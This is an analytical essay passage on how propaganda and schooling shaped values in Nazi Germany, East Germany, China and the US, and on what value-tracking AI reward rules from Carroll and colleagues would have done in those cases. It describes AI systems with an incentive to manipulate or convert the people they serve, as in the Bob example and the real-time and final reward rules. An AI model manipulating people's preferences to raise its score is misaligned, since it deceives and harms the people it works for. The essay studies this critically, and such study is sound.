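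The narrowing between 1997 and 2002 is better evidence, because it also appears among people interviewed in both years. Once East Germans lived under the same system as West Germans, some of them moved towards Western views. If the gap had reflected only old regional differences, it should have stayed the same. Becker and colleagues accept this kind of evidence and conclude that communism certainly had lasting effects, though they think many estimates of the size of those effects are too high.

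### How many believers kept the faith

Belief in communism itself seems to have faded much faster than East German support for state provision. In the mid-to-late 1990s the political scientists William Miller, Stephen White and Paul Heywood asked people in five formerly communist countries whether they had ever believed in communist ideals and whether they still did. Econlib's *Belief in Communism*, a blog post about their book, gives the answers:

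| Country | Had ever believed | Still believed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 60% | 19% |
| Ukraine | 52% | 17% |
| Slovakia | 36% | 23% |
| Czech Republic | 29% | 15% |
| Hungary | 29% | 21% |

In Russia and Ukraine, about two-thirds of the people who remembered believing had stopped, compared with only about a quarter in Hungary. The share of people who remembered believing varied by a factor of two between countries, but the share who still believed was roughly a fifth in all of them.

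These figures depend on memory, which is a poor guide to what people thought under a dictatorship. Some respondents may have been too embarrassed to admit that they had believed, while others may have only pretended to believe and later remembered it as sincere. The questions also don't cover when people stopped believing. Some may have stopped when Soviet tanks entered Budapest in 1956 or Prague in 1968, well before communist rule ended. And because some people hold communist ideals even in democracies, we can't say without a comparison group how many would have held them in the 1990s if communists had never governed them.

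With those reservations, the contrast with East Germany is suggestive. People know whether they are communists, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc gave them an obvious reason to reconsider. Few would trace their opinion on who should pay for their mother's care to the GDR, so they may never have had a reason to re-examine it. An AI that watched for the decline of an official creed could therefore miss attitudes that formed alongside it and outlasted it.

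### China's new politics textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government replaced the politics textbooks in senior high schools everywhere except Shanghai. A ministry document setting out the wider reform had called for education to give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used the change to measure what a textbook can do. From official documents they drew out five main aims:

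- confidence that the government follows the law and deserves its authority;
- acceptance of "socialist democracy", in which citizens take part in politics under the Communist Party's leadership;
- support for a market economy that the state guides and corrects;
- a national identity that includes both the Han majority and ethnic minorities;
- concern for the environment.

The list includes both goals that many democracies share and goals that serve the ruling party, sometimes on the same page. One new section of the politics textbook encouraged students to value their right to vote, while another taught them that participation without the party's leadership inevitably leads to disorder.

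Provinces adopted the new books in different years, and each began with the students who were just entering senior high school. Those already enrolled kept the old books and took a university entrance exam based on them. Two students from one province who started high school a year apart could therefore have studied entirely different politics courses. In spring 2013 Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, about two-thirds of whom had used the new books. They estimated the effect with an equation that amounts to

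attitude = province effect + year-of-entry effect + β × new textbook

where "new textbook" is 1 for students who used the new books and 0 for the rest, and β is the change that the books caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust in officials was 0.3 points higher among Beijing students who entered high school in 2007, the year Beijing switched, than among those who entered in 2006. If trust rose by 0.1 points between the same two years in Sichuan, which kept the old books until 2010, the equation would credit the new books with the remaining 0.2 points.

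This method, known as difference in differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between Beijing and Sichuan and of changes that happened across the whole country at once. Its results could still be wrong if something else affected only the first students with the new books in each province. Cantoni and colleagues checked school spending and changes of provincial leadership, and neither altered the results.

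The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that students moved in the direction the government wanted.

| Attitude | Effect of the new books | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 | Yes |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 | Yes |
| Scepticism about free markets | +0.19 | Yes |
| Belief that officials are honest and public-spirited | +0.16 | Yes |
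| Doubts about unrestricted democracy | +0.16 | Borderline |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a citizen of the world | +0.07 | No |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | +0.06 | No |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | No |

These shifts are modest. The share of students who rated their trust in local government 4 out of 5 was nearly 12 percentage points higher among those with the new books, but the most common answer was still 3. The effect can also be expressed as a persuasion rate, the share of people who adopted a view after exposure among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all the questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. A VoxEU summary of an early version of the study gave a figure of around 20%, which overstates the typical effect in the final paper. For comparison, earlier research had put the persuasion rate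 of the American channel Fox News at about 3 to 8%.

The reform failed on identity and the environment, but a lack of text explains only the environmental failure. The phrase "environmental protection" went from no appearances in the old books to four in the new, whereas "election" went from 2 to 120. Cantoni and colleagues also suggest that students may have seen green policies as a threat to economic growth, another government goal. But the term for the Chinese nation as a whole went from 1 appearance to 100 and students' sense of identity barely changed, so repetition was evidently not enough.

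### What students believed and what they did

The students were good at exams, but they do not seem to have just repeated the textbook. The questions on trust did not resemble exam questions, and the answers varied widely, with about 65% of students rating their trust in local government at 3 or lower. Trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-governmental institutions did not change, so the new books had not simply made students more trusting or more polite.

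Preference falsification is harder to rule out. The new books may have taught students what they could safely say as well as what to think. Cantoni and colleagues promised confidentiality, avoided forbidden topics, and found similar effects among cautious and less cautious students. This is reassuring, but it can't show what a student privately thought.

Some of the change may also have come from accurate information. Students with the new books were 8 points more likely to know that villagers elect their village heads, which is a reason to consider China a little more democratic. The same students also learned to distrust political activity outside the party's control. Because they received the information and the persuasion together, the survey cannot show how much each contributed.

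The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Students with the new books were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have bought shares, which fits their greater scepticism about markets. This is a large difference, since only about one student in ten had bought any. They were no more likely to have worked with minority students. Voting and membership of political groups did not change significantly either, but undergraduates had few chances to vote, and first-year students had arrived in Beijing after its last local election.

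To guess at later effects, Cantoni and colleagues used the Asian Barometer, a survey that covers older people. Among educated respondents in mainland China, those with more trust in local officials were less likely to have demonstrated or refused to pay taxes. If the students followed the same pattern, the new books would make them about 15 to 20% less likely to do either. That calculation assumes that trust itself deters protest. But a bad experience with officials could both destroy someone's trust and lead them to protest, in which case teaching trust in school would prevent fewer protests than the figure implies.

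Some caution is warranted because the students came from only 29 provinces. When the researchers treated each province as a single unit, the probability of seeing such a large effect on trust by chance rose from 0.6% to about 6%. The response rate was also only 18.6%. In a follow-up survey of 347 students who had skipped the first, the effects went in the same direction on eight of twelve measures, but the sample was too small for precise estimates.

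Peking University students are also unusual. They had mastered the textbooks well enough to get into one of China's best universities, but they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government. The books' effect on other teenagers might have been larger or smaller.

### A film and a protest movement

*The Birth of a Nation*, released in 1915, was the first American blockbuster. It told a fictional story about the founding of the Ku Klux Klan, full of racist stereotypes, and toured the country for five years. Because the film reached different counties at different times, Ang (2023), in a paper also titled *The Birth of a Nation*, could compare racial violence with the timing of its arrival. He found that lynchings and race riots rose sharply when the film arrived in a county.

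The organisers of the tour may have preferred places where they expected a racist film to sell well, so simply comparing counties could confuse the film's effect with existing differences between them. Ang therefore predicted the film's route from the locations of theatres that existed before its release and so had not been built because of it. With this method he found that the tour significantly increased support for the Klan in the 1920s. He also found that counties on the route still have more hate crimes and hate groups a century later.

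The three findings don't deserve equal confidence. The evidence for the rise in violence comes from timing within each county, so permanent differences between counties cannot easily explain it. The 1920s result assumes that towns with theatres did not differ in other ways that attracted the Klan, but they may have been larger, richer or better connected by rail. The link to the present has the weaknesses Kelly identified in studies of historical persistence, since it compares places across a hundred years in which much else happened. Kaestner (2023) re-examined the evidence for all three findings in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*.

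The film drew on the Lost Cause, a racist retelling of the American Civil War. *Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023) studied how the spread of this story shifted opinion and behaviour on national reunification as well as racial discrimination. A story can reconcile former enemies while harming other people, and an AI that measured only national unity might have counted the spread of the Lost Cause as an improvement.

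Movements against racism can also have lasting effects. In *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, Soumyajit Mazumder (2018) examined surveys of more than 150,000 people. White Americans in counties that had civil rights protests in the 1960s were more likely, decades later, to support affirmative action and less likely to express resentment of black Americans. As with the film, earlier local differences might explain some of the pattern, because activists may have chosen to march where they expected people to be receptive.

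The protests and the film both changed attitudes locally, and both seem to have had effects long after the people involved had moved away or died. Researchers detected both by comparing counties. A tracker therefore couldn't use measurements of size and duration to prefer one change to the other.

### A ban that backfired

After the First World War, several American states banned German from their schools, hoping to make the children of German immigrants more American. The economist Vasiliki Fouka studied those children as adults in *Backlash*, first circulated in 2014. They were less likely than similar people unaffected by the bans to volunteer for the army in the Second World War, and more likely to marry other German-Americans and give their children distinctly German names. Cantoni and colleagues cite her work as a reason to doubt, before seeing their own results, that Chinese students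 would believe an official textbook.

These outcomes are all actions, so preference falsification (people hiding their real views) is less of a concern than with survey answers. Giving a child a German first name was also a rather risky way to express a view in a country that was at war with Germany or soon would be.

The American states attacked something that families valued and could maintain at home, whereas most Chinese teenagers probably had no firm opinion about the role of state-owned companies before they read the textbook. The Chinese reform also failed to change students' sense of identity. In Germany, too, Nazi teaching seems to have had more effect where it matched older prejudices. These cases suggest that schools persuade children most easily when the adults at home agree with the lesson or have no strong view of it, though a handful of cases from very different countries can't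 establish this as a rule.

### How long the effects lasted

The durations in the table below run only to the last measurement, so an effect may have lasted longer. The Chinese students answered about one to four years after leaving school, and their new attitudes may last for life or may already have gone. The East German gap was still there in 2017, after 27 years. Former communists are the only group here in which most people seem to have abandoned the belief, though some kept it.

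Propaganda's effects can also persist in the people exposed to it or pass to others. The Germans surveyed about Jews in 2006 had attended Nazi schools themselves, so their prejudice had lasted within their own lifetimes. Almost nobody who saw *The Birth of a Nation* on tour was alive a century later. If the film still affects the counties where it was shown, it does so through families, local organisations or habits that new residents pick up.

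The cases are not a fair sample of attempts to change people's attitudes. A campaign that everyone ignored leaves little to measure, and researchers have more reason to publish a surprising effect than a finding of no effect. The table can show that attitudes sometimes last for decades after a programme of this kind, but it can't show how often. The final column is a judgement based on the design of each study and the objections to it.

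| Case | Method | Size of effect | Last measured | Confidence in the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi schooling | Comparison of birth cohorts | 4 to 6 points more committed antisemites | 61 years after the regime fell | Fairly high |
| Communist rule in East Germany | East against West, by age and over time | 15 to 18 points more support for state provision in 1997, less by 2017 | 27 years after reunification | High that life in the GDR mattered, low that its teaching did |
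| Belief in communist ideals | Recollection, with no comparison group | From 29–60% who had ever believed to 15–23% | Within about a decade of the collapse | Low |
| Chinese textbooks | Staggered introduction by province | About 0.2 standard deviations on trust, democracy and markets; no clear effect on identity or the environment | 1 to 4 years after leaving school | Fairly high |
| *The Birth of a Nation* | Timing of the film's arrival, and location of older theatres | More lynchings and riots, then more support for the Klan | About a century, for counties rather than people | Moderate for the early violence, low for the present day |
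| Civil rights protests | Comparison of counties | Less racial resentment and more support for affirmative action among white residents | Several decades | Low to moderate |
| Bans on German in schools | Comparison of children with and without a ban | Stronger German identity, the opposite of the aim | About two decades | Moderate |

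## Running the tracking rules through the German case

Whether a value-tracking AI would have adopted the prejudice that Nazi schooling left behind depends on its tracking rule. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules in one mathematical model. They wrote about one person using one AI system and did not discuss Germany, so the claims below about what an AI would have done there are inferences from their definitions and the German surveys.

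### A model in which minds can change

AI researchers usually describe a decision problem by listing the possible states of the world, the actions open to the AI, how each action changes the world, and a reward function, which gives every outcome a score. The AI looks for the policy, or plan of action, that earns the highest total score. In this standard model, called a Markov decision process, the reward function never changes.

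Carroll and colleagues added the person's state of mind, meaning anything that affects how they judge an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same event −100 today and +100 next year. The AI's actions can change the world, the person's state of mind, or both.

In their example of Bob, the AI at each step either shows him conspiracy material, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or does nothing, which lets him go back to being a sceptic. He scores an exposure at −100 as a sceptic and at +100 as a believer. In a second example with the same structure, the person scores being left alone at +10. With that figure for Bob too, the totals over H steps are

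exposing Bob every time = −100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100H − 200

leaving Bob alone = 10H

Over two steps, Bob's satisfaction totals 0 with exposure and 20 if he is left alone. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

A stronger dislike of the first exposure would only delay this. If the first exposure costs C, each later one earns g, and each step of being left alone earns b, conversion pays when

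H > (C + g) / (g − b)

Bob's numbers give 2.2. If he hated the first exposure ten times as much (C = 1,000), the answer would be 12.2, and an AI that planned thirteen steps ahead would still convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person can be more satisfied on average after the change than before it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause it.

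Someone might object that Bob's −100 is too small, because a man who dreads becoming a believer should count all the years he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that Bob the believer could inflate his scores in the same way, and each would keep inflating his scores to outweigh the other's, without end.

Shortening the AI's horizon helps only in some cases, because it rules out slow methods of influence but also makes the AI ignore delayed harms. A recommender system that looks only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would avoid it because clickbait makes users lose trust in the recommendations.

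In the second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired but welcomes once she has energy. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but an AI that has only their scores must treat them the same way.

### Eight rules for whose judgement counts

In the table, r(m, t) is the score that a person in state of mind m gives to what happens at step t. The state of mind is m₀ at the start, mₜ at step t and m_H at the end, and Σ sums over all steps. When outcomes are uncertain, the AI maximises the expected total.

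| Rule | What the AI maximises | In plain words | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(mₜ, t) | People judge each moment as they live through it | The AI converts him |
| Final reward | Σ r(m_H, t) | People judge everything by their views at the end | The AI converts him |
| Initial reward | Σ r(m₀, t) | People judge everything by their views at the start | The AI leaves a sceptic alone but keeps a believer believing |
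| Natural shifts reward | Σ over t and m of P(m at step t if the AI does nothing) × r(m, t) | People judge each moment by the views they would have had without the AI | The AI leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(mₜ, t), but only with policies that leave people's states of mind to develop as they would have without the AI | The AI satisfies people at each moment and may not change their minds | The AI leaves him alone |
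| Myopic reward | r(mₜ, t) for the current step only | The AI satisfies people now and ignores the future | The AI leaves a sceptic alone but keeps exposing a believer |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(m*, t) | One chosen state of mind, m*, judges everything | It depends on which Bob the designer chose |
| ParetoUD | No single total: Σ r(m, t) must be at least as high as under inaction for every m | Every possible state of mind must find the AI no worse than its absence | The AI leaves him alone |

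"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. If several policies pass that test, the AI must choose one such that no other passing policy is better for one state of mind without being worse for another.

Anchoring corresponds to initial reward. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems trained on clicks, and final reward to chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers. They class Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward.

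They found that every rule either causes undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. Initial reward can push people away from the values it was supposed to preserve. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An AI using initial reward persuades him to become one. He comes to hate the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him. Natural shifts reward has the same problem, because Derek would have kept the ambition without the AI.

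### Later work on changing values

Later papers take up the same problem without settling which rule is right. Kanwal and Tran focus on how people's preferences develop rather than on whose judgement counts. They want an AI's influence to leave that development coherent, grounded in evidence, protected against manipulation, and endorsed by people on reflection. These conditions would presumably forbid Bob's conversion. But they apply to the influence of AI systems, so they don't cover what an AI should do when a government manipulates people.

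*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in moral preferences and may ignore illegitimate ones. It suggests reweighting the data when a change is legitimate, and using noise-resistant methods when people's answers merely fluctuate. Nazi teaching fits neither case, because it changed preferences illegitimately but not randomly. Children who had heard the same claims for years would tend to repeat them consistently, so a noise filter would keep their answers.

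Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that adapts. The strength of its pull towards a person's older values, α, changes at the rate

change in α = −η × α × d² + κ × (α_target − α)

where d is the distance between the person's values and those that suit the social environment, η sets how fast the pull weakens and κ how fast it recovers. In their simulation of a sudden change in the environment, an assistant with a fixed pull of 0.8 left its user stuck with obsolete values, while the adaptive one let the user catch up.

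The same mechanism would work badly under a dictatorship, where the people furthest from the official values are the dissidents. If η and κ are equal and the target is 0.8, the pull settles at 0.8 for a person who fits in perfectly (d = 0) and at 0.16 for a person at a distance of 2. So the assistant would help someone least to keep their old values when the pressure to abandon them was greatest.

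### Following German opinion after the war

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be extended to a society by letting each reward function represent the combined preferences of the society's members. Somebody would have to choose how to combine those preferences, and in Germany that choice would have mattered as much as the choice of date.

Suppose an AI in the American zone adopted any view that more than half of the adults expressed. According to German History in Documents and Images, the share who called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out averaged 48% between November 1945 and July 1946, and 52% between December 1946 and August 1947. The AI would have adopted that view only in the second period. In July 1946, "bad idea" led by 48% to 42%, but by August 1947, "good idea" led by 55% to 35%.

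An AI that applied the rule region by region would have reached different verdicts. In August 1947, about 60% of people in Württemberg-Baden, Hesse and West Berlin supported "good idea", but only 50% in Bavaria did.

It is also unclear how an AI should act when a majority gives such a vague answer. Treating it as a mandate for racial laws would have gone well beyond the evidence, but an AI that read it as a wish for jobs and public order might have done nothing alarming.

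The 1996 and 2006 surveys are easier to apply because they directly measured opinion on the rights of Jews living in Germany. In Voigtländer and Voth's sample, 60.5% of respondents favoured equal rights, 18% chose the middle of the scale and 21.5% were opposed. An AI following the majority would therefore have protected those rights.

This result does not depend much on the generation that went to Nazi schools. People born in the 1930s made up about 17% of the sample. Even if they had all favoured equal rights and then all switched sides, supporters would lose their outright majority but still outnumber opponents by 43.5% to 38.5%.

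The other questions were less reassuring. Of the respondents, 45.7% agreed that Jews exploit their status as victims and 34.4% disagreed. An AI that required an outright majority would have adopted neither view, but one that followed the largest group would have accepted the hostile claim. When asked about a Jew marrying into the family, 25.7% were uncomfortable, 25.4% were positive and 49% were neutral. An AI that ignored the neutral answers would have sided with the uncomfortable group, which was larger than the positive group by 0.3 percentage points.

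Local rules would have been even more dangerous. In Lower Bavaria 48% opposed equal rights, compared with 10% in Hamburg. Opponents outnumbered supporters in Lower Bavaria as long as more than 4% of people there chose the middle answer. An AI that let the larger side decide in each district could have ended equal rights there, based on a regional sample much smaller than the national one.

An AI that followed the average answer would have hardly moved. People born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher than everyone else on the seven-point scale, so their effect on the national average was

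0.17 × 0.35 ≈ 0.06 points

That raises the average from 3.15 to about 3.21, still well below the midpoint of 4. The same calculation raises the share of committed antisemites from 3.6% to about 4.6% (0.17 × 5.8 percentage points). The second change is proportionally much larger, so an AI that gave extra weight to strong feelings would have been affected more. Both figures leave out people born in the 1920s and anyone who picked up the prejudice second-hand, so they probably understate the total effect.

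### Why the danger was greatest under the regime

By 1996 the lasting effect was small nationally because five in six respondents had been born in other decades, and everyone had been free to hear other views, for half a century in the West and since 1989 in the East. Neither protection existed under the Nazis. Each year another class of children finished Nazi schooling, and the government punished dissent, so even people it had failed to persuade had reason to give the official answer. The government had also taken citizenship away from German Jews in 1935, so an AI that counted only citizens would have left out the people with the most to lose.

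The timing of the murders suggests that slow changes in opinion were not the main danger. Children who started school in 1933 were only about 18 when the war ended, so most of the adults who organised and carried out the Holocaust had finished school before Hitler took power. A guardian AI could have joined in before a new generation had grown up if it had mistaken government policy, or answers that people gave out of fear, for what Germans valued. Correcting its values in 1950 would have been too late to save the victims.

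### How quickly schooling could produce a majority

If the regime had survived, people taught in its schools would gradually have replaced those who were not. The share of adults who hold a given view is then

share = f × p1 + (1 − f) × p0

where f is the fraction of adults who went through the programme, p1 the share of them who hold the view, and p0 the share among everyone else. If p0 is below one half and p1 above it, the view gains a majority when

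f > (0.5 − p0) / (p1 − p0)

As an illustration, suppose p1 is 0.68, the share of Germans under 30 who gave the "good idea" answer in August 1947, and p0 is 0.45, an invented figure. The view then has a majority once f passes 0.05 / 0.23, or about 22%. If one adult in sixty is replaced each year, f reaches that level in thirteen years. If we count only people who started school in 1933 or later, the first of whom turned 18 in about 1945, the view would have gained a majority in about 1958.

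Older Germans were probably closer to an even split than this illustration assumes. The overall figure in August 1947 was 55%, which a p0 of 0.45 would produce only if under-30s made up 43% of adults. If they made up less than about 28%, more than half of older people also gave the "good idea" answer. Schooling may therefore have contributed less to that majority than the gap between young and old suggests.

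Under the formula, the overall share always lies between p0 and p1, so a programme can create a majority by replacement alone only if it persuades more than half of the people who go through it. About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s were committed antisemites when surveyed, so even a country made up entirely of that cohort would have had no majority for that view. But they were surveyed after decades without Nazi teaching, and p1 would probably have been higher if the regime had survived.

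The calculation rests on several assumptions, each of which could fail:

- **People keep their views for life.** If many abandon them later, p1 falls as the exposed cohort ages.
- **The exposed do not influence anyone else.** If they raised p0 from 0.45 to 0.48, the crossing point would drop from 22% to 10%.
- **The programme caused the whole gap between young and old.** If youth itself explains part of it, p1 is too high.
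- **Death and emigration are unrelated to opinion.** Fanatics who died at the front would lower the share, and opponents who fled abroad would raise it.
- **People answer honestly.** Fear can produce an apparent majority long before the formula predicts a real one.

Tomašev and colleagues keep the same people throughout their simulations, so they don't model this kind of replacement. They acknowledge that this makes their model a reasonable approximation only within a generation. The model therefore can't show what a fast-updating AI would do as a government gradually filled the adult population with its former pupils.

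### Satisfying people now or at the end

A real-time AI with a long horizon would have treated German opinion as it treats Bob's. If changing people's values would have made them unhappy for a few years but easier to satisfy for decades, it would have had a reason to change them. It would have had no particular preference for Nazi values. Depending on the trade-offs, it might have tried to turn Germans into contented democrats instead, and if it fully counted the suffering of Jews, persecution would have lowered its score enormously. So we can't say it would have supported Nazi schooling, but it would have had no objection in principle to indoctrination.

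With final reward, the result depends on when the AI expects the judging to happen. Germans in 2006 mostly favoured equal rights, so an AI in 1936 that foresaw their judgement would have had a reason to oppose the regime. But it could also have raised its score by making sure that the people who eventually judged were believers. Carroll and colleagues found that final reward makes it worthwhile to convert Bob even when the AI plans only one step ahead.

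A myopic AI has no reason to shape future public opinion. In 1943 it would have served the values Germans held at the time.

### Propaganda as "natural" change

Two of the rules are meant to prevent manipulation by comparing what happens with what would have happened without the AI. Carroll and colleagues use "natural" evolution to mean how a person's states of mind would change if the AI did nothing, and they count any departure from it as influence. This is a sensible way to isolate an AI's effects, though they warn that natural change is not necessarily good.

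But if an AI had done nothing in Germany after 1933, the Nazi government would still have rewritten the textbooks, so the hatred that children learned from them counts as natural under this definition.

An AI following natural shifts reward would therefore have adopted it. Suppose that a decree against Jews scores +100 with people the regime has convinced and −100 with everyone else, and that the convinced make up a fraction q of the population. The decree's score is

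100q − 100(1 − q) = 200q − 100

which is positive once q passes one half. If the convinced cared only half as strongly, the AI would start to approve when they reached two-thirds of the population. In either case, the government could win the AI's approval without influencing the AI at all, by teaching enough children.

Another problem with constrained real-time reward is that it forbids the AI from changing how opinion develops. In 1936 a guardian AI might have been able to distribute banned newspapers or show schoolchildren that what their teachers said about Jews was false. The rule would have prohibited both, because either would have changed what some Germans came to believe, but it would not have restricted the propaganda ministry. **A rule meant to stop the AI from manipulating people would also have stopped it from helping them resist the state's manipulation.** The AI would also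 have had to satisfy the values that the state's teaching produced, as long as it could do so without altering anyone's opinions.

Under both rules, Allied re-education after 1945 would also have counted as natural. The AI would have followed the democratic lessons for the same reason it had followed the Nazi ones, which was that someone other than the AI was giving them.

One possible repair to the rule is to compare German opinion with how it would have developed without Nazi schools. But nobody can observe that alternative, and somebody would have to decide what belongs in it. Someone who removed the Nazi curriculum but kept churches, families and the older school system would already be assuming that the curriculum was an illegitimate influence and the others were not, a judgement the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

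For a guardian AI, even "doing nothing" is hard to define. If the AI already ran the railways when the regime took power, it would help the government by continuing and disrupt the whole country by stopping. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to specify, and advise more caution about influence in those cases.

### Anchoring in 1932 or in 1947

An AI anchored to German values in 1932 would not have adopted what Nazi schools later taught, but it would have kept the prejudices that already existed. Voigtländer and Voth describe an 1881 petition, with 265,000 signatures, for the government to restrict Jewish immigration, exclude Jews from teaching and the army, and revoke their legal equality. The AI would have kept giving weight to whatever support these demands still had in 1932, even after most Germans later rejected them.

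With no surveys from before 1933, the AI would also have had to infer Germans' values from other evidence, most obviously elections. The Nazis were the largest party after both national elections in 1932, though they had no majority and many of their voters may have cared more about unemployment than about race. An AI that anchored itself to the most popular party's programme would still have committed itself to Nazism before the regime's indoctrination began.

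An AI anchored to German attitudes in 1947 would have preserved the damage done by propaganda. The occupation surveys of December 1946 classed 61% of people in the American zone as racists, antisemites or intense antisemites. As later generations became more tolerant, the AI would have treated the improvement as a departure from its goals and had a reason to reverse it.

Remeasuring people's values every few years might not help. Carroll and colleagues point out that people an AI has kept in a given state of mind may ask to stay there. In Germany, the AI's resistance to change would have shaped the answers to the next survey.

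One compromise is to weight values from several dates. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argued that a person whose values change should choose according to a weighted combination of past, present and expected future values. For a country, this would reduce the effect of picking one bad year. But in 1936 the expected future values would have included those of children then in Nazi schools, so the regime could have gained influence over the AI before those children grew up.

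### Requiring agreement, or following an ideal

ParetoUD would have kept a guardian AI from helping either the regime or its victims. The victims would prefer inaction to persecution, and a convinced Nazi would prefer inaction to the rescue of a Jewish family. Under this rule, one such objection is enough to block an action. The Nazi need not exist yet, because the rule covers every state of mind that people could come to have. In 1925, the rule could have stopped an AI from acting against antisemitism just because some people might later become fanatics.

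Bob's case shows why agreement is so rare. Over H steps, Bob the sceptic scores inaction at 10H and a plan that exposes him k times at 10H − 110k, so he prefers inaction to any plan that exposes him at all. In four of Carroll and colleagues' five examples, ParetoUD leads to the default action. In the exception, a man always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for, and the AI persuades him to aim higher. Everyone would accept the influence in some cases, but not in a country divided over whether some of its people deserve rights.

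Privileged reward avoids this paralysis because it uses a single idealised state of mind to judge everything. In the German case, the result would have depended on what the designers included in that ideal. Carroll and colleagues mention the ideal observer from moral philosophy, who is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. Full information would correct lies about Jews, but not necessarily the belief that Jews matter less. Impartiality would remove that belief, but only because the designers had decided that everyone's interests count equally.

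That seems the right decision, but it comes from the designers rather than from German opinion. Nazi officials could have defined an ideal German as perfectly loyal to his race, and an AI using the same formula would have followed him. Even with a good definition, the AI could only estimate the ideal German's judgements, because nobody has ever been in that state of mind.

### Which rules would have endorsed Nazi schooling

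The table applies the three meanings of endorsement to each rule. For approval beforehand, the AI is consulted in 1932 and can roughly foresee what the schools will do. The table includes the eight rules from Carroll and colleagues and two simple polling rules. It lists initial reward twice because the result depends on the date.

| Rule | Approval afterwards | Approval beforehand | Participation |
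|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | Yes in 1947 for the vague "good idea" answer; no in 1996 and 2006 on ending equal rights | No, since the Nazis never won a majority in a free election | Likely, if the AI trusts answers given under the dictatorship |
| Average opinion | Barely, with a shift of 0.06 points by 1996 and 2006 | Unknown, since nobody had measured it | Likely, if the AI trusts answers given under the dictatorship |
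| Real-time reward | Yes | Yes, if the programme would make people easier to satisfy | Yes, on the same condition |
| Final reward | Yes, if believers do the final judging | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, and the AI gains by creating believers |
| Initial reward, 1932 | No | Depends on how the AI reads opinion in 1932 | Only as far as opinion in 1932 supported it |
| Initial reward, 1947 | Yes, permanently | Does not arise | Too late to teach, but the AI preserves the results |
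| Natural shifts reward | Yes | Yes, for the years after enough people have changed | Yes, once the expected values favour it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Yes | Neither approves nor objects | Not by changing opinion, but the AI serves the values taught |
| Myopic reward | Yes | Depends on opinion in 1932 alone | Yes, whenever current opinion favours it |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the ideal | Depends on the ideal | Depends on the ideal |
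| ParetoUD | No | No | No, but the AI does not resist either |

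## Telling indoctrination from a change of values worth following

An AI following most of the tracking rules would have adopted the values Nazi schools taught, because it would have accepted people's values however they came to hold them. To avoid this, it would need a way to decide which changes to follow without already knowing which are good, because an AI that knew that would not need to track anyone's values.

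Nazi schooling alone is too easy a test, because even a criterion that condemned all state teaching would pass it. The harder cases are changes that seem worth following even though somebody set out to produce them. Three examples are the Allied re-education of Germany after 1945, the lessons on the environment and ethnic minorities in China's new textbooks, and the campaign against slavery. The philosophers who proposed the criteria did not apply them to these cases, so the verdicts below are inferences.

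### Re-educating Germany

After the war, the Allies also used state power to change what Germans valued. They licensed all newspapers, revised the school curriculum and turned antisemitism from official policy into a public taboo. In the American zone, they forced many people to visit concentration camps or watch films about the Holocaust.

Giles (1997), in *Stunde Null*, a collection of essays on Germany in 1945, describes the American plan as an attempt to change the German character by sociological and psychological means "without their even noticing it". He is introducing a chapter by the sociologist Uta Gerhardt, who traces the plan to wartime proposals by academics in the United States. In 1943 the émigré psychologist Kurt Lewin suggested training Germans in democratic leadership without their realising that anyone was redirecting them. He expected them to find that democratic groups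 got more done, and then to continue the process themselves.

The psychiatrist Richard Brickner compared German nationalism to paranoia. He wanted the occupiers to start from the healthy part of German society, as a doctor would with a patient's personality. The sociologist Talcott Parsons preferred to work through the economy, partly because the effort would be easiest to disguise there. He thought full employment in a competitive economy would gradually make Germans less aggressive.

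Gerhardt lists ten American programmes that followed these ideas. The military government sought out known opponents of Nazism for responsible posts and helped restore trade unions. It held the first elections in the smallest towns, where it expected more anti-Nazis to have survived. American soldiers played baseball with German teenagers, and the unofficial purpose was to show the teenagers that a group could work well without authoritarian leaders.

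Nobody could overlook an election or a denazification tribunal, so the Americans were mostly concealing the purpose of these measures rather than the measures themselves. Gerhardt rejects the charge of blunt indoctrination but writes that the programmes were meant to change the national character surreptitiously. According to Giles, the occupation's leaders wanted Germans to create the new political culture themselves, but feared that Germans would reject the plans if they suspected they were being re-educated.

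Historians disagree about whether re-education worked. Gerhardt judges the academics' contribution remarkably successful. Kater, in *Problems of Political Reeducation in West Germany, 1945-1960*, describes something closer to failure. In the summer of 1945 the military government dismissed as many as 65% of Bavaria's primary teachers, but by about 1947 at least 85% of them were back in the schools. The decline of the far-right parties sped up when the economy took off in late 1952. Prosperity was the method Parsons had recommended, so crediting it for the faster decline does not mean denying credit to re-education.

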